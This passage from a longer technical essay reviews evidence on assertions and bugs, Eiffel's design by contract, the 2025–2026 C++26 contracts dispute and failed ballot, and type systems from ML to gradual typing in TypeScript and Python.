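Casalnuovo and colleagues (2015) studied far more code: 35 million lines from 69 popular C and C++ projects on GitHub, excluding files with "test" in their names. About 4.6 percent of methods had contained assertions (10.7 percent in C++ and 2 percent in C). They counted a change as a bug fix if its description included a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error".

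Their statistical analysis examined whether a method had ever needed a bug fix and, for methods with at least one assertion and at least one fix, how many fixes they had needed. Both parts controlled for the number of lines added and the number of developers who had worked on the method. Kochhar and Lo repeated the analysis on 185 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, totaling 20 million lines, and also excluded test files.

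The table converts their coefficients into percentages.

| Change associated with each additional assertion | C and C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that a method ever needed a bug fix | −7.6% | −3.2% |
| Number of fixes, in methods with at least one of each | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| The same, in methods with many developers | −4.6% | −1.2% |
| The same, in methods with fewer developers | +1.6% (not significant) | −0.7% (not significant) |

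These effects are small. If 30 percent of methods needed a bug fix at some point, one more assertion would be associated with a drop to about 28.4 percent in C and C++, or 29.3 percent in Java. The C and C++ result is highly statistically significant mainly because the model included more than 900,000 methods. Casalnuovo and colleagues write that assertions account for about 1 percent of the variation in whether a method needed a fix, but their table implies less than 0.1 percent. The number of developers accounts for almost 9 percent.

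The models don't show that a method's first assertion matters more than later ones, although both teams conclude that it does. The first part of each model deals with a method's first bug fix, not its first assertion, and both parts use the total number of assertions. So the 3.2 and 1.3 percent for Java describe different outcomes.

Both teams also conclude that assertions help more when many developers work on a method, perhaps because newcomers can learn from them what the code relies on. The C and C++ figures support this, but in Java the difference between −1.2 and −0.7 percent is well within the margin of error.

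Some of the benefit may be hidden, because programmers often add an assertion after finding a bug. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 bug fixes from Linux and MySQL that included new assertions, and could link the assertions to the bug in 48 of them. This makes buggy methods accumulate assertions, which would weaken any link between assertions and fewer bugs. The analysis totaled assertions and bugs over each method's lifetime, so it doesn't show which came first. It also counted every assertion ever added, although developers later deleted or changed about 65 percent of them.

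### Careful authors

Good programmers may write more assertions and also make fewer mistakes, in which case files with many assertions would have fewer bugs even if the assertions did nothing. There is some evidence that good programmers do write more assertions. Chang reports in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, a Microsoft Research article about the 2006 study, that the engineers who used assertions productively tended to be well trained and experienced. The researchers didn't think that forcing everyone to use assertions would work well, and wanted a culture of using them instead.

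The GitHub studies compared developers who had added assertions to a method with those who had worked on the same code without adding any. In the Java projects, the typical developer who added assertions had made 50 percent of the changes to the method, compared with 33 percent for the others. In both studies, the developers who added assertions also had more experience with the method, measured by the number of changes they had made to it.

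These comparisons are flawed because someone who changes a method ten times has ten chances to add an assertion. Frequent contributors would be more likely to have added one even if everyone were equally likely to do so with each change. The measures also don't capture a programmer's general skill. Still, the people who know a method best may well make fewer mistakes in it, and neither team included ownership or experience in its analysis of bugs. A fairer test would randomly assign similar programmers to write with or without assertions.

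Casalnuovo and colleagues mention two small experiments in which Müller and colleagues gave computer science graduate students tools for adding assertions to C and Java. Assertions seemed to reduce the effort of extending existing code but increase the effort of writing new code, and they improved reliability slightly. The experiments included too few students for firm conclusions.

### Assertions in test code

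Programmers also use the word "assertion" for a statement in a test file that compares a result with the expected answer:

```
in the program:   assert r < y
in a test file:   assert divide(17, 5) = (3, 2)
```

An assertion inside a program can check every division the program performs, including those with inputs nobody thought of, while an assertion in a test checks one answer and is never run by customers. Researchers sometimes fail to distinguish the two. For example, *How the Experience of Development Teams Relates*, a study of test classes (the parts of a Java program that hold its tests), traces test assertions back to Turing, whose assertions were conditions inside the program.

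The difference matters for the one study that disputes the link with fewer bugs, *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* by Counsell, Hall and colleagues. It examined the test classes of two Java systems from a London telecoms company, and counted a method as defective if a later bug fix had changed its code.

| | Methods in test classes | Defective, without assertions | Defective, with assertions |
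|---|---|---|---|
| System one | 10,504 | 8.74% | 8.69% |
| System two | 12,038 | 11.23% | 13.78% |

Counsell and colleagues concluded that methods with assertions were neither more nor less defective than methods without them. In the second system, however, the gap is too large to put down to chance. By a standard test, a gap that large would have a probability of about 0.3 percent if there were no real difference. But the study did not adjust for method length. Longer methods tended to have more assertions, and they also offer more places for mistakes.

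Even with that correction, the study couldn't refute the GitHub results, which came from code outside test files. A defect in a test method is an error in the test, so it isn't evidence about whether assertions in the program being tested would have prevented or exposed bugs.

### Assertions written by language models

Recent research on AI-written assertions has also focused on tests. In *DeCon* (2025), four language models wrote assertions for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. About 62 percent of the assertions were incorrect, including 8 percent that wouldn't compile. At least one of the models, CodeGen, was already several years old, so newer models may do much better.

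An incorrect assertion in a test can make a good program fail or a bad one pass. *DeCon* proposes having a language model also write postconditions and using them to detect incorrect assertions. This should help when the model's mistakes in the two are unrelated. But if the model has misunderstood the exercise, the postcondition may contain the same error as the assertion, much as with the programmer who wrote r ≤ y.

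*Assertion Messages with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Code* (2025) covers only the messages that failed test assertions display. Messages written by people scored 3.24 on the study's main rating, compared with 2.76 for the model Codestral. Including the test code's comments in the model's input raised its score to 2.97.

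## Contracts between program parts, from Eiffel to C++26

A failed assertion shows that something has gone wrong, but often not which part of the program someone should fix. The French computer scientist Bertrand Meyer addressed this in the mid-1980s with Eiffel, a programming language built around an approach he called design by contract. In Eiffel, a routine (procedure) can state a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. Whoever writes the calling code must make sure the precondition is true, and whoever writes the routine must then make sure the postcondition is true. Each can rely on the condition the other is responsible for.

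Meyer concluded that the body of a routine shouldn't test its own precondition. If the caller and the routine both test it, the program gets longer and it's unclear which of them is responsible for the test. His rule avoids the repeated checks that Hoare described as over-engineering. In Eiffel the programmer writes the condition once, outside the body, and decides separately whether the program should check it at run time.

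### A stack with three places

A stack is a pile of items that you can add to or remove from only at the top. This one has a fixed capacity, and `old count` means the value of count before the call:

```
class STACK
    push(x)
        require   count < capacity
        ensure    count = old count + 1  and  top = x
    pop
        require   count > 0
        ensure    count = old count − 1
    invariant
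        0 ≤ count  and  count ≤ capacity
```

The last condition is a class invariant, an idea from Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972). Hoare wanted to prove that a program using, say, a set of numbers still works when an array stores the set. As in the proof for loops, if the invariant is true when the program creates the object, and no routine leaves it false, then it is true between any two calls, though it may be false inside a routine. The argument also needs information hiding, because it fails if other code can change count directly.

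Suppose the capacity is 3. The type of condition that fails determines who has to fix the program:

| What happens | Condition that fails | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| A caller pushes a fourth item | Precondition of push: 3 < 3 | The caller's author |
| A caller pops an empty stack | Precondition of pop: 0 > 0 | The caller's author |
| push stores a second item but leaves count at 1 | Postcondition of push: 1 = 1 + 1 | The author of push |
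| A new routine, shrink, sets capacity to 2 while the stack holds 3 items | Invariant: 3 ≤ 2 | The author of shrink |

These verdicts assume the contract is right. If users need a stack that never fills up, the mistake is in the precondition of push.

The contract is also too weak for a proof. A version of push that wiped out all the earlier items would still satisfy its postcondition, so nobody could use it to prove that pushing 1, pushing 2 and popping leaves 1 on top. To rule this out at run time, the program would have to copy the stack before each push and compare the two afterwards. In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2013), Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, including Meyer, tested Eiffel and C# data structures against more complete contracts and found twice as many bugs as with the usual ones.

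### What a subclass may change

A subclass is a variant of a class that can replace some of its routines. Code written for STACK may receive an object of a subclass without the programmer knowing, so the subclass must still satisfy STACK's contract. Meyer's rule is that a subclass may weaken a precondition or strengthen a postcondition, but not the reverse.

A growing stack, for example, makes more room when it is full, so its push needs no precondition. Callers that ensure count < capacity are unaffected. But suppose another subclass keeps the last place free, so its push requires count < capacity − 1. A caller with two items on a stack with capacity three would satisfy the contract of STACK but violate the subclass's contract.

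Meyer's rule follows from the "Rules of Consequence" in Hoare's 1969 proof system. If push is proved to meet a contract with a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition, it also meets the original contract, so proofs about its callers remain valid.

Eiffel builds this into the language by joining the old and new preconditions with "or" and the postconditions with "and". For the subclass that keeps a place free, the combined precondition is "count < 3 or count < 2", which is the same as "count < 3". The stricter condition has no effect, so the subclass must still handle a third item.

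### Contracts in other languages

Later designers took over Eiffel's contracts but disagreed about whether to check them while the program runs or prove them beforehand.

| System | How programmers write contracts | How tools check them | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JML, late 1990s | Special comments in Java | At run time or by proof | Still a research tool |
| D, 2001 | Part of the language | At run time | Still in the language |
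| Spec#, 2004 | An extension of C# | Both | Microsoft Research ended the project |
| .NET Code Contracts, 2010 | Calls to a library | Both | Microsoft abandoned it |
| Ada 2012 | Part of the language | At run time | Still in the language |
| SPARK 2014 | Ada's notation, in a subset of Ada | Mainly by proof | In use for safety-critical software |

The researchers who found the TimSort bug wrote their specification in JML. Rustan Leino, who helped design Spec#, later created Dafny, the language that most of the recent experiments with AI-written proofs use.

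SPARK is the closest of these to the original research. Its tool examines one routine at a time, assuming the routine's precondition and trying to prove its postcondition. At each call, it also tries to prove the precondition of the routine being called. If some code calls push without first making sure there is room, the proof fails at that call, before anyone runs the program. Maurer had described this division into separate proofs in 1979. Many SPARK users, however, prove only that their code can't cause errors such as overflow or reading outside an array, which is much less than full correctness.

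### What programmers put in their contracts

*Are Practitioners Writing Contracts?* (Patrice Chalin, 2006) measured how much Eiffel code consists of assertions. The proportion was higher than in other languages, which suggests that built-in support encourages programmers to write them. The difference may also exist because programmers who already liked contracts had good reason to choose Eiffel.

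Estler, Furia and colleagues (2014), again including Meyer, studied 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java for *Contracts in Practice*. Their total of more than 260 million lines of code counts the same projects repeatedly across 7,700 revisions, which average about 34,000 lines each. They chose projects that used contracts, so their results don't show how common contracts are. They found that programmers changed the bodies of routines much more often than the contracts. This supports Maurer's claim that most changes would leave other proofs intact, although these contracts were usually weaker than a proof would need.

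*Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (2014), by Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, examined the contracts in open-source C# projects. About three-quarters only checked that some data was present, typically that a value wasn't null (the special value for "no object"). The developers they interviewed pointed to the effort of writing contracts, poor tools and lack of training. When the team used a tool to suggest further contracts, developers accepted more detailed conditions for purposes they already had in mind, but didn't try using contracts for new purposes.

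Most of these C# contracts therefore specified very little. A null check is useful, but it doesn't describe what a routine does. Microsoft's documentation now recommends nullable reference types instead of Code Contracts. With these types, the compiler warns about values that might be null without needing a contract.

### Would a contract have saved Ariane 5?

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after it took off on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off but was still running, and the value became too large because Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. The guidance unit shut down, and its backup, running the same software, had already failed in the same way.

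Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argued in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* that this was a mistake in reusing software. They said the limit should have been a precondition in the code, so that anyone reusing the routine would have had to check that Ariane 5 respected it. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash.

Ken Garlington, an engineer who worked on flight control software, wrote a detailed rebuttal. According to the official inquiry, the Ariane 4 engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these could never get too large and wanted to keep the processor's load below 80 percent. The same engineers might well have left out the precondition too. If they had included it and checked it in flight, the check would have failed at the same moment as the conversion, and the guidance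 unit would have had no better way to respond. The check could not have failed on the ground either, because nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

Garlington is right about runtime checks, but Jézéquel and Meyer's case for the contract as documentation is stronger. The inquiry found that the reasons for leaving the variables unprotected were buried in a mass of documents, where outside reviewers were unlikely to see them. A limit written next to the code would have been easier to find, but someone would still have had to compare it with the new trajectory, which the project's reviews had failed to do.

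### Four ways to run a C++ contract

People have been proposing contracts for C++ for more than twenty years. The standards committee put them into the draft of C++20 but removed them in 2019. According to *C++26 Contract Assertions, Reasserted* (Doumler, Berne and colleagues, 2025), a study group then spent five years on a new design, known by its document number, P2900. The committee adopted it in February 2025 by 100 votes to 14, with 12 abstentions.

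think-cell's *Trip Report* gives a short example, a function that returns the absolute value of a number:

```
inline int abs(int x)
    pre  (x != INT_MIN)
    post (r: r >= 0)
{ return x < 0 ? -x : x; }
```

INT_MIN is the smallest integer, so the precondition rules out the overflow that a Cleanroom review could easily miss. The person who builds the program normally decides what happens to the check, by choosing one of four "evaluation semantics":

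| Semantics | What happens if someone calls abs with INT_MIN |
|---|---|
| Ignore | The program makes no check, and the overflow has unpredictable results |
| Observe | A violation handler runs, which can report the error, and the program then continues into the overflow |
| Enforce | The violation handler runs, and the program then stops |
| Quick-enforce | The program stops immediately, without running the handler |

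Doumler and colleagues suggest ignoring a check inside a loop that must run fast, enforcing it where people need diagnostic messages, and using quick-enforce in less thoroughly tested code where speed matters less. Observing is useful when a company adds checks to a running system and doesn't want an error in one of them to shut it down.

### Objections from the creator of C++

Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, opposes the design. In August 2026, Stroustrup, Garcia and colleagues called it bloated and untried in *P2900 Contracts’ fundamental flaws*. They would accept a simpler version of contracts, presented as a debugging aid rather than a safety feature.

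One objection is that programmers can't count on the checks. Compilers process the many files of a large C++ program separately. Suppose two files use `abs`, and someone builds one with enforce and the other with ignore. Each compiled file may contain its own copy of `abs`, but the program keeps only one. If that copy has no checks, even the file built with enforce may call `abs` unchecked.

Doumler and colleagues reply that this is no worse than having no contract, since an ignored check can't make a correct program incorrect. They point out that C's older `assert` has worse problems with mixed settings, and that anyone who needs a guaranteed check can write an ordinary if-statement. They oppose making every check compulsory because programmers would then leave out or delete the slow ones. Their reply answers the claim that contracts make existing programs less safe, but it doesn't help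 a programmer who removes an if-statement because the contract seems to make it redundant, as Meyer's advice would suggest.

Stroustrup and colleagues also complain that important parts are missing. C++26 has no equivalent of Eiffel's `old`, so it can't directly express that push increases count by 1. It also has no class invariants, and its contracts don't apply to virtual functions, which a subclass can replace. That leaves the stack's preconditions and a weaker version of its postconditions.

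Contracts for virtual functions entered the draft of the next version, C++29, in June 2026. Ganetsky (2026), in *WG21 2026-06 Brno Hybrid Meeting Minutes*, records 55 votes for and 10 against, with 23 abstentions. Under the new rule, unlike Eiffel's, the program evaluates both preconditions when code written for STACK calls push on a subclass, and failing either one is a violation. So a caller that pushes a fourth item onto a growing stack violates STACK's contract, even though the subclass could have handled the item. The subclass that keeps a place free can impose its stricter precondition on callers written without knowledge of it. The proposal defends this as a better fit for existing code, but C++29 would no longer guarantee the property that made the subclass rule useful in proofs.

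The critics' most practical complaint was that no production software used the new contracts, so there can't yet be any evidence about their effect on errors. GCC, one of the main C++ compilers, included them as an experimental feature in version 16.1, released in April 2026. In August the status page of Clang, another major compiler, still listed them as unsupported. Doumler and colleagues had pointed to complete implementations in modified versions of both compilers, but a working compiler doesn't provide the experience that comes from years of use. By October, C++ Stories had published a beginner's tutorial, *C++26 Contracts* (2026), with instructions for GCC.

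### The failed ballot

In March 2026 the committee approved the finished C++26, including contracts, by 114 votes to 12, with 3 abstentions. Sutter, who supports contracts, says they were the main reason for the opposition. The document then went to the national standards bodies for an international ballot.

Falco, Voutilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Returning C++26 for the Evaluation It Skipped*, urged those bodies to vote no. They granted that the committee had broken no rules, but argued that it had counted votes instead of resolving objections. The study group had handled 63 papers in ten months, too many for most members to follow. They also claimed that members had never been polled on whether to approve the design as a whole, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the February 2025 vote.

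Despite a majority in the committee, the ballot failed, for the first time in the history of C++. Individual experts vote in the committee, but countries vote in the ballot, which fails if more than a quarter of those voting are opposed. With 26 countries voting, seven votes against would be enough to defeat it. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that five countries voted against C++26 because of contracts, although they had not previously raised concerns about them.

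At its November meeting the committee again refused to remove contracts, but it added a label, `enforced`, that programmers can attach to a condition in the source code. If a labeled condition is false, the program can't continue past it, whatever the build settings. This largely answers the objection about unreliable checks, at least when programmers remember to use the label. The committee approved the revised C++26 by 111 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. As of 21 November 2026, ISO had not published the standard, and a second ballot was still to come.

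### Preconditions in the standard library

C++26 also includes a hardened standard library, with preconditions that ordinary programmers don't have to write themselves. For example, the library's `vector` is a list that can grow, and asking for item number i has always had the precondition that i is less than the list's length. In the past, the standard allowed anything to happen if a program violated this precondition, and the program often read or overwrote unrelated memory. The hardened library treats the violation as a contract violation.

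According to Sutter (2025), the checks cover dozens of operations on lists, strings and similar components, and rebuilding a program adds them without any change to its code. Sutter cites a Google article that attributes 40 percent of the serious memory-safety exploits seen in real attacks over the past decade to out-of-bounds accesses.

Google had already introduced such checks across hundreds of millions of lines of code. Sutter's March 2026 report gives the results:

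| Measure | Google's result |
|---|---|
| Average loss of speed | 0.3% |
| Bugs already fixed | More than 1,000 |
| Bugs it expects to prevent each year | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Fall in the rate of segfaults | 30% |
| Services that opted out completely | 5 |
| Places in the code that bypass a check | 7 |

A segfault is a crash caused by an invalid use of memory. Some of the 30 percent fall may only reflect a change in how programs crash, because a failed check can stop a program before it segfaults. The figures also come from the company that introduced the checks. Still, this is far stronger evidence than anyone has for contracts that programmers write themselves, and the loss of speed, which is the usual reason for turning checks off, was small.

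Apple also uses the hardened library, but Sutter gives no separate figures for its effect there. He cites an Apple engineer, Oliver Hunt, who reported that stricter rules applied to about 4 million lines of WebKit, Apple's browser engine, would have prevented most of its past exploits. Those rules restrict how programmers may use C++ in general, so we can't credit the benefit to checked preconditions alone.

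Both sides of the contracts dispute cite Google's 0.3 percent figure. Sutter presents the hardened library as a success of C++26, and in 2025 he called it the first use of the new contracts. Stroustrup and colleagues use the same figure to argue for checks that are always on, and point out that the libraries companies use rely on their own assertion macros instead of `pre` and `post`. The standard defines a failed library check as a contract violation, but Google's results came from the older macros, so they are not evidence that the new contract syntax works well in practice.

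## Type checking, from theorem provers to TypeScript and Python

The C++ function `abs` had a written precondition that x is not the smallest integer. The type `int` before x is also a condition, though few people would call it a contract. It requires x to be an integer, and the compiler checks this at every call before the program runs, so a call such as `abs("hello")` fails to compile. A type checker is a tool that makes such checks.

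Hoare counted type checking among the triumphs of theory. This is only partly right, because types entered programming from two directions.

### Machine formats and paradoxes

Early compilers had to distinguish whole numbers from floating-point numbers, because the machine stores and adds them differently. In *Several Types of Types in Programming Languages*, Martini (2015) investigated when people began to call this distinction a type. The FORTRAN manual of 1956 called it a "mode". "Type" first appeared as a technical term in the report on Algol 58, which came out of a meeting in Zurich between an American and a European group. Neither group's draft had used the word, and the American one sorted data into "classes". Martini found no sign that anyone at the meeting borrowed the term from logic. Alan Perlis, who was there, later said that logicians and language designers had taken the same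 English word for roughly the same purpose.

In logic, types were a defense against paradoxes. One such paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Bertrand Russell avoided this by arranging things in levels and letting a set contain only things from a lower level, so that nobody can state the paradox. The preface to *Principia Mathematica* described the effect of types as entirely negative, since they forbid some inferences and permit no new ones.

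James Morris brought this idea to programs in his 1968 thesis at MIT. His type system accepted only expressions that could not cause certain errors, and he acknowledged that it would also reject some harmless ones. Even so, language researchers and logicians kept working separately for years and several times discovered the same thing independently. They came to recognize the connection through the Curry–Howard correspondence, which William Howard described in a 1969 manuscript. It matches types with logical statements and programs with proofs. For example, a function that turns any A into a B corresponds to a proof that A implies B.

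The logician Haskell Curry had anticipated much of this in 1949. He used "type" to separate memory words holding instructions from those holding data, and proved that well-typed programs don't go wrong. Like Turing's talk on assertions that same year, his work had no influence that Martini knows of.

### A type for theorems

The strongest link between types and proof research is the programming language ML. In 1972 Robin Milner built a proof checker called LCF at Stanford, which colleagues used to work on proving a simple compiler correct. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, proofs took up too much memory, and users couldn't easily add new proof commands.

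At Edinburgh, Milner solved the memory problem by storing only the theorems and discarding the steps. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof. But then the system had no record to check, so it needed some other assurance that a supposed theorem had a proof. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type, which means that a program can create values of that type only through a fixed set of operations. A much simplified version might look like this:

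```
abstract type theorem
    reflexivity(a)               produces  a = a
    symmetry(a = b)              produces  b = a
    transitivity(a = b, b = c)   produces  a = c
```

The first operation is an axiom and the other two are inference rules. Users can write arbitrarily complex programs to search for proofs. If one of these programs returns the text "1 = 2" as a theorem, the type checker rejects the program, because text is not a theorem. The reasoning is the same as for the stack's class invariant. Every operation produces a proved statement if it receives proved statements, and no other code can access the data inside.

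Milner and his assistants designed ML as the language for writing these proof programs and gave it strict types to protect the theorems. These types can't protect against a mistake in the rules themselves. HOL, a later system based on LCF, had rules for introducing definitions that seemed "obviously correct" until two users independently noticed that a definition could make the logic inconsistent.

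ML's types also had to be flexible. In Lisp, a programmer could write one procedure that worked on lists of anything, but a mistake might only show up later as a baffling bug. Stricter languages such as Algol 68 prevented the mistake and the flexible procedure alike. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, showed how to have both. One of his examples is `map`, which applies a function to every item in a list:

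```
map : (α → β) × (list of α) → (list of β)
```

Here α and β stand for any types. Given a function from words to their lengths, `map` turns a list of words into a list of numbers. The programmer doesn't have to write down the type of `map`, because the checker works it out by solving equations. For instance, `map` applies the function to items of the list, so the function's input type must equal the type of the items.

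Milner reported that the checker had been in use for nearly two years and was a "valuable filter" that caught a significant proportion of programming errors, though he gave no counts.

At first only LCF users had access to ML. Luca Cardelli, then a graduate student, wrote a compiler that let people use ML without LCF, according to *The History of Standard ML* by MacQueen, Harper and Reppy. The paper traces ML's influence to OCaml, F#, Haskell and Scala, and to the many languages that offer types like `map`'s under the name "generics".

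So a widely used feature came out of research on proof, but not from Hoare's rules. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) quotes the computer scientist John Reynolds as saying that the development of type systems had been "quite separate" from that of Hoare logic.

### Progress and preservation

Type soundness is the theorem that a program accepted by the type checker cannot commit a stated class of errors when it runs. Milner proved a version of it in 1978, and his slogan was that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Most researchers now prove it in two parts, a method that Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen pioneered in 1994 and Robert Harper simplified:

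- Progress: a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step.
- Preservation: if a well-typed expression takes a step, the result has the same type.

The online textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Type Systems* illustrates this with a tiny language of numbers and booleans (true or false). In it, `succ` adds 1, `pred` subtracts 1, and `iszero` tests for 0. With the names written out, the typing rules are:

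```
true and false are booleans, and 0 is a number

if e is a number,
    succ(e) and pred(e) are numbers, and iszero(e) is a boolean

if c is a boolean, and e1 and e2 both have type T,
    (if c then e1 else e2) has type T
```

Here is an expression that satisfies the rules, followed to its end:

| Expression | Type | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| if iszero(pred(succ(0))) then succ(0) else 0 | number | pred(succ(0)) becomes 0 |
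| if iszero(0) then succ(0) else 0 | number | iszero(0) becomes true |
| if true then succ(0) else 0 | number | the program takes the first branch |
| succ(0) | number | none, because this is the value 1 |

The program always had a next step until it reached a value, as progress requires, and the type in the second column never changed, as preservation requires. By contrast, `succ(true)` is stuck, meaning that it is not a value and no evaluation rule applies to it. The typing rules exclude such expressions.

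Preservation means that a well-typed program stays well typed at every step, much as a loop invariant holds on every iteration. Progress then guarantees that the program never gets stuck. As with partial correctness, it may still run forever.

The proof goes through the rules one by one, so it can also expose a badly designed rule. Suppose a language designer adds a rule that `succ` of a boolean is a boolean. Preservation still holds, but `succ(true)` now passes the type checker even though it is stuck, so the proof of progress fails at the case for the new rule.

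A soundness proof covers the whole language, so someone has to write it only once. After that, checking a program takes a few seconds, and every program that passes gets the guarantee. The guarantee is much weaker than that of a program proof. For example, the faulty division program that answered 1 remainder 5 for 10 divided by 5 is well typed. The checker can also reject safe programs. It rejects "if false then 0 else true" because the branches have different types, although the expression would safely produce true.

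Timany and colleagues point out two more gaps in the usual theorem. It doesn't cover programs that use escape hatches, which most languages provide to let programmers bypass the checker. It also doesn't guarantee that abstract types keep their contents private. A language could satisfy progress and preservation even if its information hiding were completely broken, and Milner's theorem type would be worthless there. They recommend a stronger theorem that defines a type by how its values behave, which is closer to Milner's original approach.

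### Null references and option types

Hoare introduced one of the best-known holes in a type system. In 1965 he was designing types for references in the language ALGOL W. A program uses a reference to find a record, such as a customer's details. The reference's type fixes what kind of record that is, so the compiler can check before the program runs that the record has, say, a name field. *Null References*, the abstract of his 2009 talk at QCon London, describes his goal as making every use of references "absolutely safe".

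Hoare then added the null reference, which points to no record at all, "simply because it was so easy to implement". Null fits every reference type, so the checker accepts code that reads a customer's name, and the program fails if the customer is null. Hoare called this his billion-dollar mistake, estimating the damage over forty years without giving a calculation. *Null References* (Crick, 2012) reproduces his abstract, which ends with the remedy of declaring which references can never be null. Hoare wrote that he had rejected this solution in 1965.

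ML and its relatives express the same distinction with an option type. The earlier search programs returned 0 when the key wasn't in the list, and a caller who forgot about that case would try to read item 0. With an option type, the search returns either `none` or `some(p)`, where p is a position:

```
case search(list, key) of
    none     :  print "not found"
    some(p)  :  print list[p]
```

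`search` returns an option rather than a position, so the checker rejects `list[search(list, key)]`. To use the position p, the programmer has to specify what happens when there is none. Many languages also provide a shortcut that takes the value and crashes if it is missing, but a reader can at least see the shortcut in the code.

This moves a runtime check into the type checker, and it could replace most of the C# contracts that Schiller and colleagues examined. Eiffel made the same move with its void safety rules, which use the surrounding code to determine when a reference cannot be null. According to a blog post in Communications of the ACM, a machine-checked proof supports the soundness of these rules, including in the tricky case of objects that the program hasn't finished setting up. The proof uses Isabelle/HOL, a descendant of LCF. Converting older projects to void safety can be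 painful, according to the same post.

### Mixing typed and untyped code

JavaScript and Python were designed without static type checks. Values still have types, but a mismatch causes an error only when the faulty code runs, and sometimes not even then. By the 2000s, companies had large programs in such languages and couldn't stop to rewrite them.

Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha proposed a way to add types piece by piece in *Gradual Typing for Functional Languages* (2006). They introduced an unknown type, written ?, for code that has no annotation. An ordinary checker asks whether two types are equal. Theirs asks whether they are consistent, which means that they agree wherever both are known:

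```
number      and  ?             consistent
?           and  string        consistent
number      and  string        not consistent
number → ?  and  ? → string    consistent
number → ?  and  string → ?    not consistent
```

Consistency is deliberately not transitive. If it were, the first two lines would imply that number is consistent with string, and the checker would accept everything.

Suppose `double` requires a number, and an untyped part of the program passes it x, which contains the text "five". The checker accepts the call because ? is consistent with number, but it inserts a cast, a runtime check where the untyped value enters typed code. When the program runs, the cast fails and the program stops there with an error. Siek and Taha proved that a program accepted by their checker either produces a value of the right type, runs forever, or stops at a failed cast. A program with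 no unknown types has no casts that can fail, so for such programs this result is ordinary type soundness.

Functions are harder to cast. If typed code expects a function from numbers to numbers and receives an untyped one, no single check can establish that it will always return a number. The cast therefore wraps the function in another one that checks each result. Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen had devised this technique in 2002 for contracts, along with a way to decide which code to blame when a check fails. Philip Wadler and Findler later proved that, with types, the blame always falls on the less precisely typed side of the boundary.

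### The price of the casts

*Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues, 2016) measured how much sound gradual typing slowed programs in Typed Racket, a mature gradually typed language in which each module is either typed or untyped. The researchers ran every combination of typed and untyped modules for each benchmark program. A program with six modules has 2⁶ = 64 combinations, from fully untyped to fully typed.

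Fully typed versions were often about as fast as untyped ones, and sometimes faster, but some partially typed versions ran more than a hundred times slower. In these, values constantly crossed the boundaries between typed and untyped code, and each crossing could add checks or another layer of wrapping. Gradual typing is meant to let a team convert its program one module at a time, and a team that does so has to pass through partially typed versions. The paper concluded that, with the technology of the time, sound gradual typing was dead.

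The prospects for sound gradual typing improved somewhat the next year. Bauman, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2017), in *Sound Gradual Typing: Only Mostly Dead*, ran the same benchmarks on an experimental compiler that optimizes code while it runs. On typical benchmarks it removed more than 90 percent of the overhead, though a program that had taken 100 times as long would still take about 11 times as long. Muehlboeck and Tate (2017), in *Sound Gradual Typing Is Nominally Alive and Well*, designed a new language in which every object carries the name of its class, so that a cast only has to compare names. They reported minimal overhead even on benchmarks chosen to cause trouble, but a new language doesn't help people who already have a large JavaScript codebase.

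### Why TypeScript and Python left the casts out

Microsoft released TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, in 2012. Its compiler checks the types and then deletes them, leaving plain JavaScript without any casts. This program passes the checker, even with its strict settings on:

```
const names: string[] = ["Ada", "Tony"];
const items: (string | number)[] = names;
items.push(7);
for (const n of names) console.log(n.toUpperCase());
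```

The second line treats a list of strings as a list of strings or numbers. It doesn't copy the list, so `names` and `items` are the same list, and the third line puts a 7 into it. The program prints ADA and TONY, then crashes, because a number has no `toUpperCase`.

Meyer's rule for subclasses explains the mistake. Adding to a list of strings has the precondition that the new item be a string, while the wider list also accepts numbers. Because the list of strings has the stricter precondition, it can safely stand in for the wider list when code only reads it, but not when code might add to it. Java allows the equivalent assignment for its arrays but checks every stored item at run time, so it would stop the program at the third line.

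TypeScript's designers knew about this. Their published design goals rule out a sound type system in favor of "a balance between correctness and productivity". Existing JavaScript passes lists this way all the time, mostly to code that only reads them, and a sound checker would reject many programs that work. Another goal was to add no runtime cost, which excludes casts. Most of the results on speed came later, so the designers can't have been reacting to them, but the hundredfold slowdowns suggest that the designers avoided a real problem.

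Python's type hints date from a 2014 proposal, PEP 484, by Guido van Rossum, Jukka Lehtosalo and Łukasz Langa. By default, Python leaves checking the hints to separate tools such as mypy, and the proposal states that its authors have no desire ever to make hints mandatory. Many programmers don't seem to run the tools. *Python 3 Types in the Wild* (Rak-amnouykit, McCrevan and colleagues, 2020) found that public projects with type hints rarely passed either of two checkers, though some of the reported errors were false alarms.

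Without casts, a wrong value can pass through much of a program undetected. If `double` returns n * 2 and untyped code passes it "five", JavaScript computes NaN ("not a number") and keeps running, while Python repeats the text and returns "fivefive". A sound gradual language would stop with an error at the call.

TypeScript and Python keep the notation and most of the reasoning from type theory, but give up the theorem that a program that passes the type checker will run without type errors. Type checking in these languages is instead a tool for finding errors, much as assertions became at Microsoft once nobody needed them for a proof.

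### How many bugs a checker finds

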